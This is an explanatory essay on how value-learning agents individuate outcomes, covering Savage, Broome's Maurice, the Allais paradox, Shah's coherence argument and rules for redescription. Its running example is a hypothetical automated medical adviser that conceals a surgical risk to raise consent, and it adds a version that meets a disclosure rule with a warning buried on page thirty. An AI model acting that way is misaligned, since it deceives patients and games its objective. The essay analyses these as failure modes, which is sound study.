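# How a value learner decides which differences between outcomes matter morally

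## What it means for two histories to be the same outcome

A value learner is an agent that infers what is worth bringing about from evidence, such as people's choices, feedback and moral judgements, instead of pursuing a goal its designers wrote down. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximize an initially unknown utility function, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. A utility function assigns a number to each possible result, with higher numbers for better results. The approach appeals to people who think human values are too complicated to program by hand. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, thinks it may be the best hope of building a superintelligent machine that isn't disastrous. Implementations remain scarce, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based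 Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A value learner needs to know what the outcomes are before it can work out how good they are. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares a value learner with an image recognizer, which classifies images much as a value learner classifies outcomes. Soares then asks, "What are outcomes?" Unlike images, which come as grids of pixels, outcomes do not come already separated from one another. A person or an algorithm has to decide whether a patient's recovery after an honest consultation is the same outcome as a recovery after a deceptive one, and no known method makes such decisions reliably.

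### Histories, outcomes and the map between them

A world-history is a complete course of events, including how each result came about. An outcome is a set of world-histories that count as the same when evaluated. An outcome partition puts every world-history in exactly one outcome.

Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds. For example, the proposition that it is raining is the set of worlds where it rains (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats outcomes the same way, so "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the set of all worlds where it stands in Rome, whatever else varies among them. These sets can overlap, unlike the cells of a partition, but they can easily be used to form one. "The tower is in Rome" and "it is raining" together divide the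 worlds into four cells, one for each combination of true and false.

A history includes both a result and the route to it, because people may care about the route. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who chooses. If histories recorded only end states, no later step could recover information about the process.

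Now take a utility function U that gives every history h a number. It splits into two parts:

U(h) = u(f(h))

The function f maps each history to an outcome, and u assigns each outcome a utility. If f maps two histories to the same outcome, they must have the same utility.

Any utility function U over histories can be written as u(f(h)), where f maps each history h to an outcome and u assigns that outcome a utility. For example, f can give every history its own outcome. It can also merge all histories that have equal utility, which gives the coarsest partition that fits U. Any refinement of that partition fits too. An agent that already knows all of U acts the same way whichever of these partitions it uses. A value learner, however, has evidence about only a few histories and must extend it to the rest. A judgement about one history carries over to another if f maps both to the same outcome.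 If f merges histories that differ in value, no choice of u can give them different utilities, so the learner has to infer f along with u instead of fixing f in advance.

The input to f also has to be described in some vocabulary, which can change. In an example from Soares, programmers train a system to produce diamond, using labels that count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a nuclear model of physics, with protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic atoms. It may now find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between nearly all the results it can bring about. The failure is in the map from histories to outcomes, since the value assigned to diamond hasn't changed.

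### An adviser who can keep quiet about a risk

Suppose an automated medical adviser wants patients to have an operation. The operation is worth 10, and going without it is worth 4. The operation carries a risk, which the adviser can disclose or conceal. Patients agree with probability 0.6 if the adviser tells them of the risk and 0.9 if it does not. That makes four histories:

| What the adviser does | What the patient does | Outcome, if only the operation counts | Utility |
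|---|---|---|---|
| Tells | Agrees | Operation | 10 |
| Tells | Refuses | No operation | 4 |
| Conceals | Agrees | Operation | 10 |
| Conceals | Refuses | No operation | 4 |

If the adviser's outcomes record only whether the operation took place, the expected utilities are:

- telling: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6
- concealing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

So the adviser conceals. The fault is in f, which maps the first and third rows to the same outcome. The arithmetic is correct, and 10 and 4 may be the right figures for honest cases.

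Splitting those two rows lets the adviser value an operation differently when it follows concealment, but does not by itself make the adviser honest. Suppose such an operation is worth 10 − d. Concealing then scores 9.4 − 0.9d, and telling scores higher only if d is greater than 2. If the adviser also splits the two refusals, and deducts d for a failed attempt at concealment as well as a successful one, concealing scores 9.4 − d and the threshold falls to 1.8. If d is 1.9, the adviser tells patients about the risk under the second partition but not under the first.

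An unsure adviser could hedge. In a design that Petersen describes and Nick Bostrom adapted from Dewey, the agent considers many candidate utility functions, weights each by how likely it is to be the right one, and acts on the weighted average. Suppose the adviser gives probability q to the view that a concealed operation is worth only 5, and the rest to the view that concealment makes no difference. Concealing then scores 9.4 − 4.5q, so the adviser keeps concealing until q passes 0.4.

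That works for a couple of candidates but not for all of them, because the number of partitions grows very fast with the number of histories. The adviser's four histories can be partitioned in 15 ways, and ten histories can be partitioned in 115,975. Five yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish 32 histories, which have more than 10^26 partitions. The learner cannot try every partition, so it needs some principle for preferring a few.

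### Merging too much and splitting too much

The adviser in the first calculation treats too many different histories as the same outcome, so its score does not reflect its concealment. The problem grows with the adviser's skill. If a cleverer deception raised agreement to 0.99, the score would rise to 9.94. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Disclosure is one of the unconstrained variables here. Patching the goal does not help much because, as Soares argues, a system with one route forbidden takes the nearest route still open. An adviser required to mention the risk, for example, could do so on page thirty of a leaflet.

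It is worth seeing how an honest learning process could arrive at this mistake. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the desirability of a coarse proposition p is an average over the ways p could come true, weighted by how probable each way is given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose a disclosed operation is worth 10 and a concealed one 5, and the learner gets its evidence from clinics where doctors always disclose. Operations in those clinics average 10, so the learner is right to record 10 for "operation". But if an adviser conceals, every operation it brings about is worth 5. Concealing is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9, while the adviser calculates 9.4 because it still values each operation at 10. More data from the same clinics would not expose the error, because disclosure never varies in them. Soares makes the same point about training sets in general,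 which may miss a relevant dimension even when they cover every one their makers can think of.

If a learner treats every difference between histories as a difference in outcome, nothing it learns about one history carries over to another. Mrs Smith's operation on Tuesday and Mr Jones's on Wednesday become different outcomes, each with its own unknown utility, and since no history repeats in full detail, the learner never meets the same outcome twice. Unlimited splitting also lets any pattern of choices pass as consistent. De Font-Reaulx calls the underlying difficulty the value generalization problem: people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour could ever reveal. For example, most people value not having a scorpion in the bedroom but have never had occasion to show it.

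De Font-Reaulx answers that a person's values cohere, so a learner can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, a person who wants to avoid the flu and believes that vaccination helps will want to be vaccinated. This seems right for the scorpion case but helps less with the adviser. Reasoning from the value of health, the learner would value the operation for its health benefits however the patient came to agree to it. It would therefore merge the same two histories again, unless honesty were already among its basic values. A learner might instead keep every history separate and use evidence about one history to evaluate similar ones. But disclosed and concealed operations are alike in most respects, so the learner would have to decide which similarities count, which is the original question asked about degrees of similarity instead of sameness.

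### Savage's requirement

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with a version of this problem in the decision theory he published in 1954. In his theory, an agent chooses among acts, and each act has a consequence in each possible state of the world. The agent doesn't control which state the world is in. Savage's consequences are outcomes in the terminology used here, and the theory requires them to be as specific as possible in every way that matters to their evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone buying drinks for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to have a fixed value, and the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather".

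Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* lists conditions for a well-formed decision problem, including that a consequence's value does not depend on the act or state that produces it, and that each consequence settles everything the agent intrinsically cares about. If honesty matters, the adviser's two-outcome problem meets neither condition. Savage handled such cases by subdividing the consequences. In the article's example, having $500,000 in ten years becomes two consequences, one after 60 percent inflation and one after 10 percent. In the same way, "operation" becomes "operation after disclosure" and "operation after concealment".

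Savage's requirement is sound advice for somebody who knows what they care about, but a value learner's job is to find out what people care about. To check whether "operation" is specific enough, it would already need to know whether concealment matters. The requirement correctly describes a finished partition but gives no procedure for finding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to one of Savage's axioms: it is reasonable only if whoever sets up the problem already knows something about the agent's beliefs, which Savage hoped to infer from the agent's preferences.

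Petersen finds the same circularity in machine learning. The ways a world could be are too fine-grained for even a superintelligence to track (many rearrangements of a chair's particles would leave it looking and feeling the same), so the agent must abstract to the relevant aspects, and its goals seem to determine which aspects are relevant. Petersen warns that abstractions that help to achieve a goal are hard to separate from abstractions that make the goal look achieved. For example, if the adviser picked its partition by the score it could reach, it would prefer the one that leaves out concealment, which lets it score 9.4.

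Adding detail to consequences just in case it matters also causes a problem in Savage's theory. His theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. Suppose that hearing of the risk never makes a patient more willing to have an operation. Then the states are three types of patient: 60 percent agree either way, 30 percent agree only if they do not know the risk, and 10 percent refuse either way. The theorem requires preferences over an act that yields "operation after disclosure" for all three types, including the patients who refuse once they know. No adviser could perform that act, and adding detail to consequences creates more such impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it requires preferences only over propositions that the agent thinks possible. It also works with any level of detail, but only because it takes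 the desirabilities of the finer propositions as given, and a value learner has yet to learn them.

### "The same outcome apart from the manipulation"

People often describe a manipulated result as the same outcome, except with manipulation. This implies that the two histories share something definite that remains when the manipulation is taken away, and that they differ in no other respect. In symbols, it must be possible to describe each history by a pair (r, m), where m records whether there was manipulation and r records everything else relevant, and the two histories must agree on r and differ on m. If both claims hold, the learner can keep what it knows about r and only has to learn the difference that m makes. For the adviser, that difference is the number d.

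Subtracting one fact from another may leave no remainder. In *Semantic Arithmetic*, Yablo takes up a question from Wittgenstein: when someone raises an arm, what remains of that action once we take away the arm's upward movement? Yablo suspects that the real puzzle is why we feel sure, before looking, that something definite is left. Some subtractions clearly fail. If we take the redness away from scarlet, no colour is left. *The Limits of Subtraction* (2017), a commentary on Yablo's later work, argues from an analogy with photographic subtraction that in some cases nothing interesting remains. In the adviser's case there are, if anything, too many candidates for the remainder. If we remove the concealment from "she agreed because she did not know the risk", what remains might be that she agreed, that she agreed for some other reason, or only that she faced a decision.

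It is also unclear whether the histories differ in only one respect. Concealment changes what the patient believes, whether her consent is informed, and sometimes whether she has the operation. Of the 90 percent who agree after concealment, a third would have refused if told, so disclosure would not have led to "the same operation, but with disclosure" for them. The value of d depends on a separate choice of which unmanipulated history to compare with theirs.

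## Why any set of choices can be made consistent by redescribing outcomes

Any set of choices can be made consistent by dividing outcomes finely enough. When someone's choices look contradictory, a value learner may have merged outcomes that the person values differently, and splitting those outcomes would remove the contradiction. But enough splitting also removes contradictions that come from carelessness or confusion. A learner that keeps splitting until the choices are consistent therefore cannot tell from consistency alone whether it has divided the outcomes correctly.

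### Maurice's holidays

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, and Mamou (2018) retells it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. No ranking of the three options fits his preferences, because he prefers another option to whichever one is ranked first.

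Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. So there are two ways of staying at home, and we can rank four outcomes instead of three:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

All three of his choices fit this ranking. Redescription splits an outcome by adding detail to its description, which seems fair here if Maurice really does mind looking like a coward. But the same ranking would fit his choices if he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular. If people may redescribe outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no set of choices, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

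Broome used this problem to criticize moderate Humeanism, the view that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. If every pattern of choice can be made consistent by redescribing outcomes, that condition excludes nothing, and the view becomes that any preferences are rational. Broome concluded that rationality must limit redescription in some way. Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't assess whether that description is legitimate. This may answer the objection to moderate Humeanism, but it doesn't solve the problem for a value learner, which has to find the description itself.

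### Labelling every option with its menu

Splitting "home" was enough for Maurice, but a more general method works for anyone. Let A be a menu of options and let C(A) be the option a person picks from it. Replace each option x with the pair (x, A), meaning "x, chosen from menu A", and define

u(x, A) = 1 if x = C(A), and 0 otherwise.

Every choice the person makes now maximises u. Choices from different menus can conflict only if the menus share options, and each labelled option appears on only one menu. The construction makes no assumptions about the person, so it works even if they choose by tossing a coin.

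Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, describe how relabelling affects another consistency rule, using Sen's example of a guest who politely avoids the largest slice of cake. Under this rule, anyone who picks an option from a large menu must also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. After relabelling, no menu contains another, so nobody can break the rule.

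Someone who chooses between three holidays two at a time can make the three choices in eight ways. Six of these fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns of choice, of which only 3.6 million, or about one in ten million, fit a ranking. A learner that assumes the person ranks the ten options can therefore predict a great deal. If it sees someone choose home over Rome and Rome over mountaineering, it can predict that they will choose home over mountaineering. But if it labels every option with the menu that option appears on, all 35 trillion patterns fit a ranking, and it can predict nothing about a pair it hasn't seen.

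The labels also create comparisons that no choice could settle. Maurice's new ranking puts "home instead of Rome" above mountaineering, but nobody can offer him a choice between the two, because if the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home is no longer "home instead of Rome". Savage's theory had a similar difficulty with acts that nobody could perform.

In the medical adviser example, suppose a learner collects verdicts from reviewers who compare case records. The reviewers prefer the operation to no operation if the doctor disclosed the risk, but prefer no operation if the doctor concealed it. These verdicts conflict if the learner has only two outcomes, "operation" and "no operation". Splitting both outcomes by whether the doctor disclosed the risk removes the conflict, and this is the split we want. But suppose the reviewers also reverse some verdicts late on Friday afternoons,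 when they are tired. Splitting the outcomes by when the verdict was given would remove that conflict too. A penalty for extra splits would stop the learner from making a split to fit a one-off slip, but the learner might still keep a split for a regular Friday effect and lose one for a serious wrong that seldom appears in the records.

### The Allais paradox and "nothing, with regret"

Expected utility theory places stricter conditions on choices under risk, and redescription can get round those too. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices between lotteries, with prizes in millions of French francs. The first is between A and B:

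- A: 100 for certain
- B: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01

The second is between C and D:

- C: 100 with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89
- D: 500 with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90

Allais thought that a reasonable person could choose A and D. A guarantees a large gain, and a prudent person values that certainty highly. C and D are almost equally likely to pay nothing, so the person chooses D for its larger prize.

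No utility function over amounts of money allows this pair of choices. For A to beat B, expected utility requires that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

For C to beat D, it requires that

0.89 u(0) + 0.11 u(100) > 0.90 u(0) + 0.10 u(500)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves the same inequality as before. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A must therefore prefer C.

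It is easier to see what has gone wrong if a draw from 100 numbered balls decides the prizes:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

If we cover the last column, the choice between A and B looks exactly like the choice between C and D. Savage's sure-thing principle tells us to ignore that column: where two options share a result, swapping it for another shared result should not change which option we prefer. (Strictly, as Baccelli and Mongin point out, the table turns Allais's lotteries into Savage's acts, and the principle differs from the axiom that Allais attacked. Philosophers usually discuss the two together.)

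Someone who picks B and draws ball 11 gets nothing, and knows that A would have paid 100 whatever happened. Someone who picks D and draws ball 11 also gets nothing, but would probably have got nothing anyway. Defenders of the sure-thing principle therefore relabel the two zeros as "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret". The first two columns then no longer match across the two choices, so the principle no longer applies.

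The relabelling also adds a utility that can be set freely. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million francs has a utility of 10 and 500 million has a utility of 12. D then has an expected utility of 1.2 and C has 1.1, so D ranks higher, as Allais wanted. If r is the utility of nothing with regret, B has an expected utility of 10.1 + 0.01r and A has 10, so A ranks higher if r is below −10. A learner that accepts the redescription would conclude that the regret is worse than 100 million francs is good. None of the other three options contains this outcome, so no other choice in the example could contradict that conclusion.

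### Three objections and a dilemma

Baccelli and Mongin object that redescriptions of this kind are trivial, incomplete and isolated from the rest of decision theory.

Relabelling the outcomes is a trivial defence because it prevents violations of the principle only by ensuring that the principle doesn't apply. A better defence would show that the principle, applied to the right outcomes, requires anyone who picks A to also pick D. The relabelled table allows A with D, but it also allows A with C.

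The redescription counts only one of two kinds of regret. Someone who picks A and draws one of balls 1 to 10 gets 100 but could have had 500, which is also something to regret, and the same goes for C. Suppose that r is −20, so that B scores 9.9, and that this other regret lowers an outcome's score by c. A then scores 10 − 0.1c, which is less than B's score when c is greater than 1. So the result depends on how large the two regrets are relative to each other.

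Baccelli and Mongin regard isolation as the most important problem. The redescription uses none of the theories of regret and disappointment that decision theorists have developed, which include rules for how much of each feeling a result produces. Baccelli and Mongin try to supply a proper theory because it might fix the other two problems.

Minimax regret is a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret on each ball is the gap between the utility a person gets and the best they could have got on that ball. With the same utilities as before, the largest regret is 2 for A and 10 for B, so the rule picks A. The largest regret is also 2 for C and 10 for D, so the rule picks C. The rule obeys the sure-thing principle and cannot produce Allais's choices. More sophisticated theories that compare options ball by ball fail in the same way. The economists Graham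 Loomes and Robert Sugden have a regret theory that does produce Allais's choices, but they assume that each option has its own separate draw, and their theory then violates the principle.

Disappointment comes from comparing a result with what the same option could have paid if another ball had been drawn. In David Bell's version, a result loses value when it falls short of the option's average payment. B pays 139 on average and D pays 50, so getting nothing is more disappointing after B than after D. This matches the intuition about regret quite well. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a very prudent person, who judges each option by its worst result, would choose A and D.

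That last step looks like a mistake. C's worst result falls 11 short of its average and D's falls 50 short, so this person would choose C. The conclusion holds if the person averages over all the balls instead. For example, if every shortfall subtracts 1, whatever its size, then A scores 10, B 9.2, C 0.21 and D 0.30, so the person chooses A and D. But this person violates the sure-thing principle, because an option's average depends on what balls 12 to 100 pay, so a result that both options share can still affect the choice.

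So none of these theories both keeps the principle and produces Allais's choices. The disappointed person violates the principle only if outcomes are amounts of money. If outcomes include the disappointment, the person maximises expected utility, but the objection about triviality returns because the principle again has nothing to apply to.

Baccelli and Mongin don't reject every redescription. They think one does better in the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns bets on an urn whose contents are partly unknown. That redescription, however, changes how the states are described as well as the outcomes. They advise developing a redescription into a proper theory before trusting it, and a value learner could do something similar. If regret explains why people choose A, their preference for A should weaken when they will never find out which ball came up. A learner could test that prediction on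 new choices, but it couldn't test a label that fits only the choices that prompted it, because such a label yields no predictions.

### Any policy maximises some utility over histories

The same construction works for artificial agents if outcomes are whole histories. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action after any history so far, and a deterministic policy leaves nothing to chance. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that every such policy maximises some utility function. For a policy π, let

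U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets the maximum score of 1 however the world responds. Shah instead gives a point for each step that agrees with the policy, which works equally well if all histories are the same length. If some histories can end early, an agent might earn more points by departing from the policy once to prolong the history. Scoring the whole history avoids this problem. Under either method, the history so far has the same role as the menu in Maurice's case.

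Shah's examples of agents that maximise expected utility for some utility function include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". The same is true of an adviser that always discloses the risk, one that never does, and one that discloses it only to patients called Smith. A learner observing any of these advisers could explain all its choices by assuming that it values acting that way.

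### What this does to coherence arguments

Many people have used expected utility theory to predict how very capable machines will behave. They start from the fact that some inconsistent agents can be led into a certain loss. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome. He will pay a pound to stay at home instead, another pound to swap that for mountaineering, and a third to swap mountaineering for Rome. He ends up with the ticket he started with and three pounds less. They argue that a highly capable agent would not let this happen, and must therefore behave as though it maximised expected utility. Such an agent would be dangerous if its utility function were even slightly wrong.

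Shah objects that every agent maximises some utility function, so the fact that a machine does so is a "vacuous constraint" on its behaviour and can't show that the machine has goals, let alone dangerous ones. A slight error in a utility function isn't always serious either. If a function that gives every history 1 or 0 wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, nothing terrible follows. Shah rejects only the inference from intelligence to goals. People may still build machines that pursue goals, and a machine with an explicit utility function probably would pursue them, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

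Maurice's loss also depends on how we divide up outcomes. He has lost three pounds for nothing only if a ticket to Rome after three swaps is the same outcome as a ticket to Rome before them. If he enjoys swapping tickets, he has paid three pounds for some entertainment. We would normally laugh at that defence because we already have views about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't contain.

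Shah notes that consistency can be more informative if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment instead of whole histories, but that snapshots leave out things we care about. If the adviser's outcomes record only whether each patient has had the operation, consistency restricts what it can do, but the outcomes leave out concealment. Whole histories include concealment, but then any behavior counts as consistent. We need a level of detail between the two, and the axioms of expected utility don't determine how much detail to include.

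Several replies to Shah try to restore some content to the argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the pressure to be coherent acts on an agent's actual preferences and so changes its behaviour. Maurice, for instance, might notice his missing three pounds and decide that he doesn't mind looking like a coward. One utility function fits him before the change and another fits him after it, but his behaviour is still different. This seems right to me, but Maurice feels the pressure only if he already thinks of the two tickets to Rome as the same.

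*A simple toy coherence theorem* shows how consistency depends on the way we group outcomes. The proof sorts outcomes into equivalence classes and looks at which class a policy chooses when more than one is available. If these choices never form a cycle, we can number the classes so that the policy always chooses the highest-numbered class available. Maurice's choices form a cycle when we use three classes, but not when we use four. The theorem does not cover uncertainty, and it works with whatever classes we give it.

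*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity*, both from 2026, question a different step, the idea that maximising expected utility protects an agent from choosing something plainly worse. They show that Savage's axioms can leave an agent indifferent between an act and an improved version of it. The axioms allow an event of positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose we improve the act by 1 unit of utility on the first piece, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The first n pieces have probability zero, so they add nothing to expected utility, and the gain on every other piece is less than 1/n. The expected gain is therefore less than 1/n for every n, so it is zero. The two acts have the same expected utility, even though the improved one is better throughout the event. The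 example needs infinitely many states, so it may not matter much for real machines, but it shows that the axioms don't guarantee everything people have claimed for them.

Training is probably a better reason than any theorem to expect consistent behaviour from machines. If a reward depends only on results, a policy that wastes effort returning to where it started will score lower than one that doesn't, and training will tend to remove it. But the policy then becomes consistent about whichever outcomes the reward distinguishes. If a medical adviser's reward counts operations, training will make the adviser more consistent at getting patients to have operations, and it will learn to conceal the risk.

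## Rules proposed for when two outcomes are different

Neither consistency nor training settles which outcomes a learner should split, so it needs some other rule. Philosophers have proposed four, mainly to decide when people like Maurice may defend their choices by redescribing them:

- Justifiers (John Broome): two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other.
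- Required indifference (also Broome): people may split outcomes as they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between any two outcomes that have no such difference.
- Actual preferences (James Dreier): two outcomes are different if and only if the person does prefer one to the other.
- Desired properties (Philip Pettit): two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

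Dreier and Pettit stated their rules less explicitly. The wording here comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose list Baccelli and Mongin use when they compare the rules.

### Broome's two rules

Broome holds that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on what someone compares it with. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, if the alternatives affect how the agent perceives the option, the description should include that effect. If they make no difference, the ranking should stay the same. So Maurice may describe staying at home more finely only if the finer description picks out something worth caring about.

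In the notation used earlier, U(h) = u(f(h)), the justifier rule restricts f and required indifference restricts u. Suppose Maurice has no good reason to care which trip he turned down. The justifier rule then treats both ways of staying at home as one outcome, while required indifference allows two outcomes but gives them the same utility. U is the same under both rules, and Maurice's choices form a cycle again. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes that Broome treats the two rules as essentially one condition.

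For Broome, a fact counts as a justifier if it makes an outcome better or worse. This rule is hard to apply even to Maurice. Filipović reads Broome as allowing Maurice's two ways of staying at home to be different outcomes if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, while Mamou takes the rule to merge them. Filipović then changes the story so that Maurice no longer minds looking like a coward, but knows that he would spend the time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can't say whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in a way that counts until we know whether Maurice may reasonably care about it, which is what we wanted to use the rule to decide.

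Baccelli and Mongin think the word "rational" is ambiguous here. In a thin sense, which excludes very little, a preference is rational if it coheres with the person's other attitudes. In a thick sense, the attitudes themselves need a justification. Sen's guest, who avoids the largest slice of cake, is rational in the thin sense as long as politeness makes sense of the choices. Applying the thick sense requires a good deal of ethics, because we would have to ask whether the occasion called for politeness, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution.

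Dreier objects that a reason that could justify someone's choice may not be the reason they had. The guest might have taken a smaller slice without thinking about manners. Baccelli and Mongin accept this but still find a modest use for justifiers. When evidence of someone's actual reason is hard to collect and the justification is obvious, an observer can assume that it was the real reason. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and we can guess why without interviewing them.

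### Why a Humean can accept neither rule

Humeans take their name from the philosopher David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines them as people who believe that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans also require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, which extreme Humeans do not.

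Moderate Humeans also accept a rule about means and ends. If you prefer the result of action A to the result of action B, and have no preference between the actions themselves, you should not prefer doing B. In the first calculation, the medical adviser assumed that nobody cares about telling or concealing for its own sake. A Humean doesn't have to assume that, and can value honesty for its own sake.

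A moderate Humean has trouble limiting redescription. Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational, so any difference between two outcomes could make a preference between them rational, and the justifier rule would then count the outcomes as different. Required indifference would limit redescription, but only by making particular preferences irrational, such as a preference between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering. Humeans therefore have to reject it.

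That leaves the moderate Humean with the emptiness problem, and Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". Dreier and Mamou both try to avoid this conclusion.

### Dreier's test

Dreier thinks Broome's rules forbid too much. If Maurice really cares which trip he turned down, his choices are rational, whether or not anyone thinks he ought to care. His choices are irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular.

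To tell these cases apart, Dreier uses preferences that no choice could reveal, such as the one for "home instead of Rome" over mountaineering. Maurice's new ranking commits him to that preference, and he can check whether he has it by imagining that staying at home were not cowardly. If he still would not prefer staying at home to mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription, so transitivity still rules out some preferences. Filipović accepts that preferences no choice could reveal make sense, since Savage's theory also requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform.

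Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing in this story suggests that she prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she may well fail Maurice's test, though her reasons seem as good as his. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she values the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than skiing, so she does prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't explain her choices.

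Dreier could reply that Mauricette's reasons split Rome and not home. Her ranking would then be:

Rome instead of mountaineering > mountaineering > home > Rome instead of home

The observer needs to check whether she would choose Rome over home if Rome did not make her homesick. But an observer who doesn't know which option to split would have to check every such preference, and Mamou thinks this is too demanding. Three options offered in pairs give six labelled outcomes and 15 comparisons, only three of which are real choices. Ten options give 90 labelled outcomes and 4,005 comparisons, only 45 of which are real choices.

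Filipović thinks the test is also too easy to pass. Suppose Herb wants only a high return on his shares, but he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If we ask him, he will say that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, so he passes. But if Herb cares only about returns, the rule about means and ends already rules out his preferences, since the alternatives on offer don't change what a share will earn. If he also cares about the pairings, his preferences are strange, but it is less clear that they are irrational.

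Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's rule to the others but doubt that an observer can often apply it. The observer has to find out whether the person can distinguish the outcomes as the theory does and whether they rank them as it does. A guest may know which slice politeness requires and take the largest anyway. Dreier suggests asking people. That might work for cake, but few people facing Allais's lotteries could say whether they count getting nothing on ball 11 as a different outcome under B and under D. They might say that they avoided B because they would have regretted it, but regret can affect a choice in ways that don't involve splitting an outcome. Baccelli and Mongin don't expect experiments to do better than questions.

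### Pettit's properties

Pettit thinks that people care about prospects because of the properties those prospects have. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. It seems odd to say that John both desires and does not desire the same prospect. Pettit's answer is that John's desires attach to the prospect's properties, so he can like that it involves a film and dislike that it would disappoint his mother.

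Pettit concludes that decision theory is incomplete without folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Decision theory starts from people's attitudes to outcomes but has no account of when two outcomes are the same, so that account must come from folk psychology. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but finds no support for the claim that folk psychology must complete it.

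Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's. They argue that the properties a person desires are the reasons for their preferences, so an observer should divide outcomes the same way under either rule. That seems wrong when properties offset each other. Suppose a patient dislikes both concealment and waiting, and is indifferent between an operation next month with full disclosure and one next week with concealment. Dreier's rule merges the two operations because the patient has no preference between them, whereas Pettit's keeps them apart. Merging them does no harm if we already know everything the patient values, but a learner that merges them loses the information it needs to predict the patient's preference when both operations are next week.

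Dreier's rule may also fail to partition histories into outcomes. A patient might be indifferent between waiting 10 days and 11, between 11 and 12, and so on, yet prefer 10 days to 40. Under the rule, each wait is then the same outcome as the next, but 10 days and 40 are different outcomes, which is impossible if each history belongs to exactly one outcome. Pettit's rule avoids this if the exact length of the wait counts as a property.

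### Mamou's theory of representation

According to Mamou, anyone who describes a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about bets on coloured balls lists only sums of money, so it assumes that no bettor enjoys the colours. Without this claim, there would be no reason to follow the theory's advice, and people could blame any inconsistency on the description.

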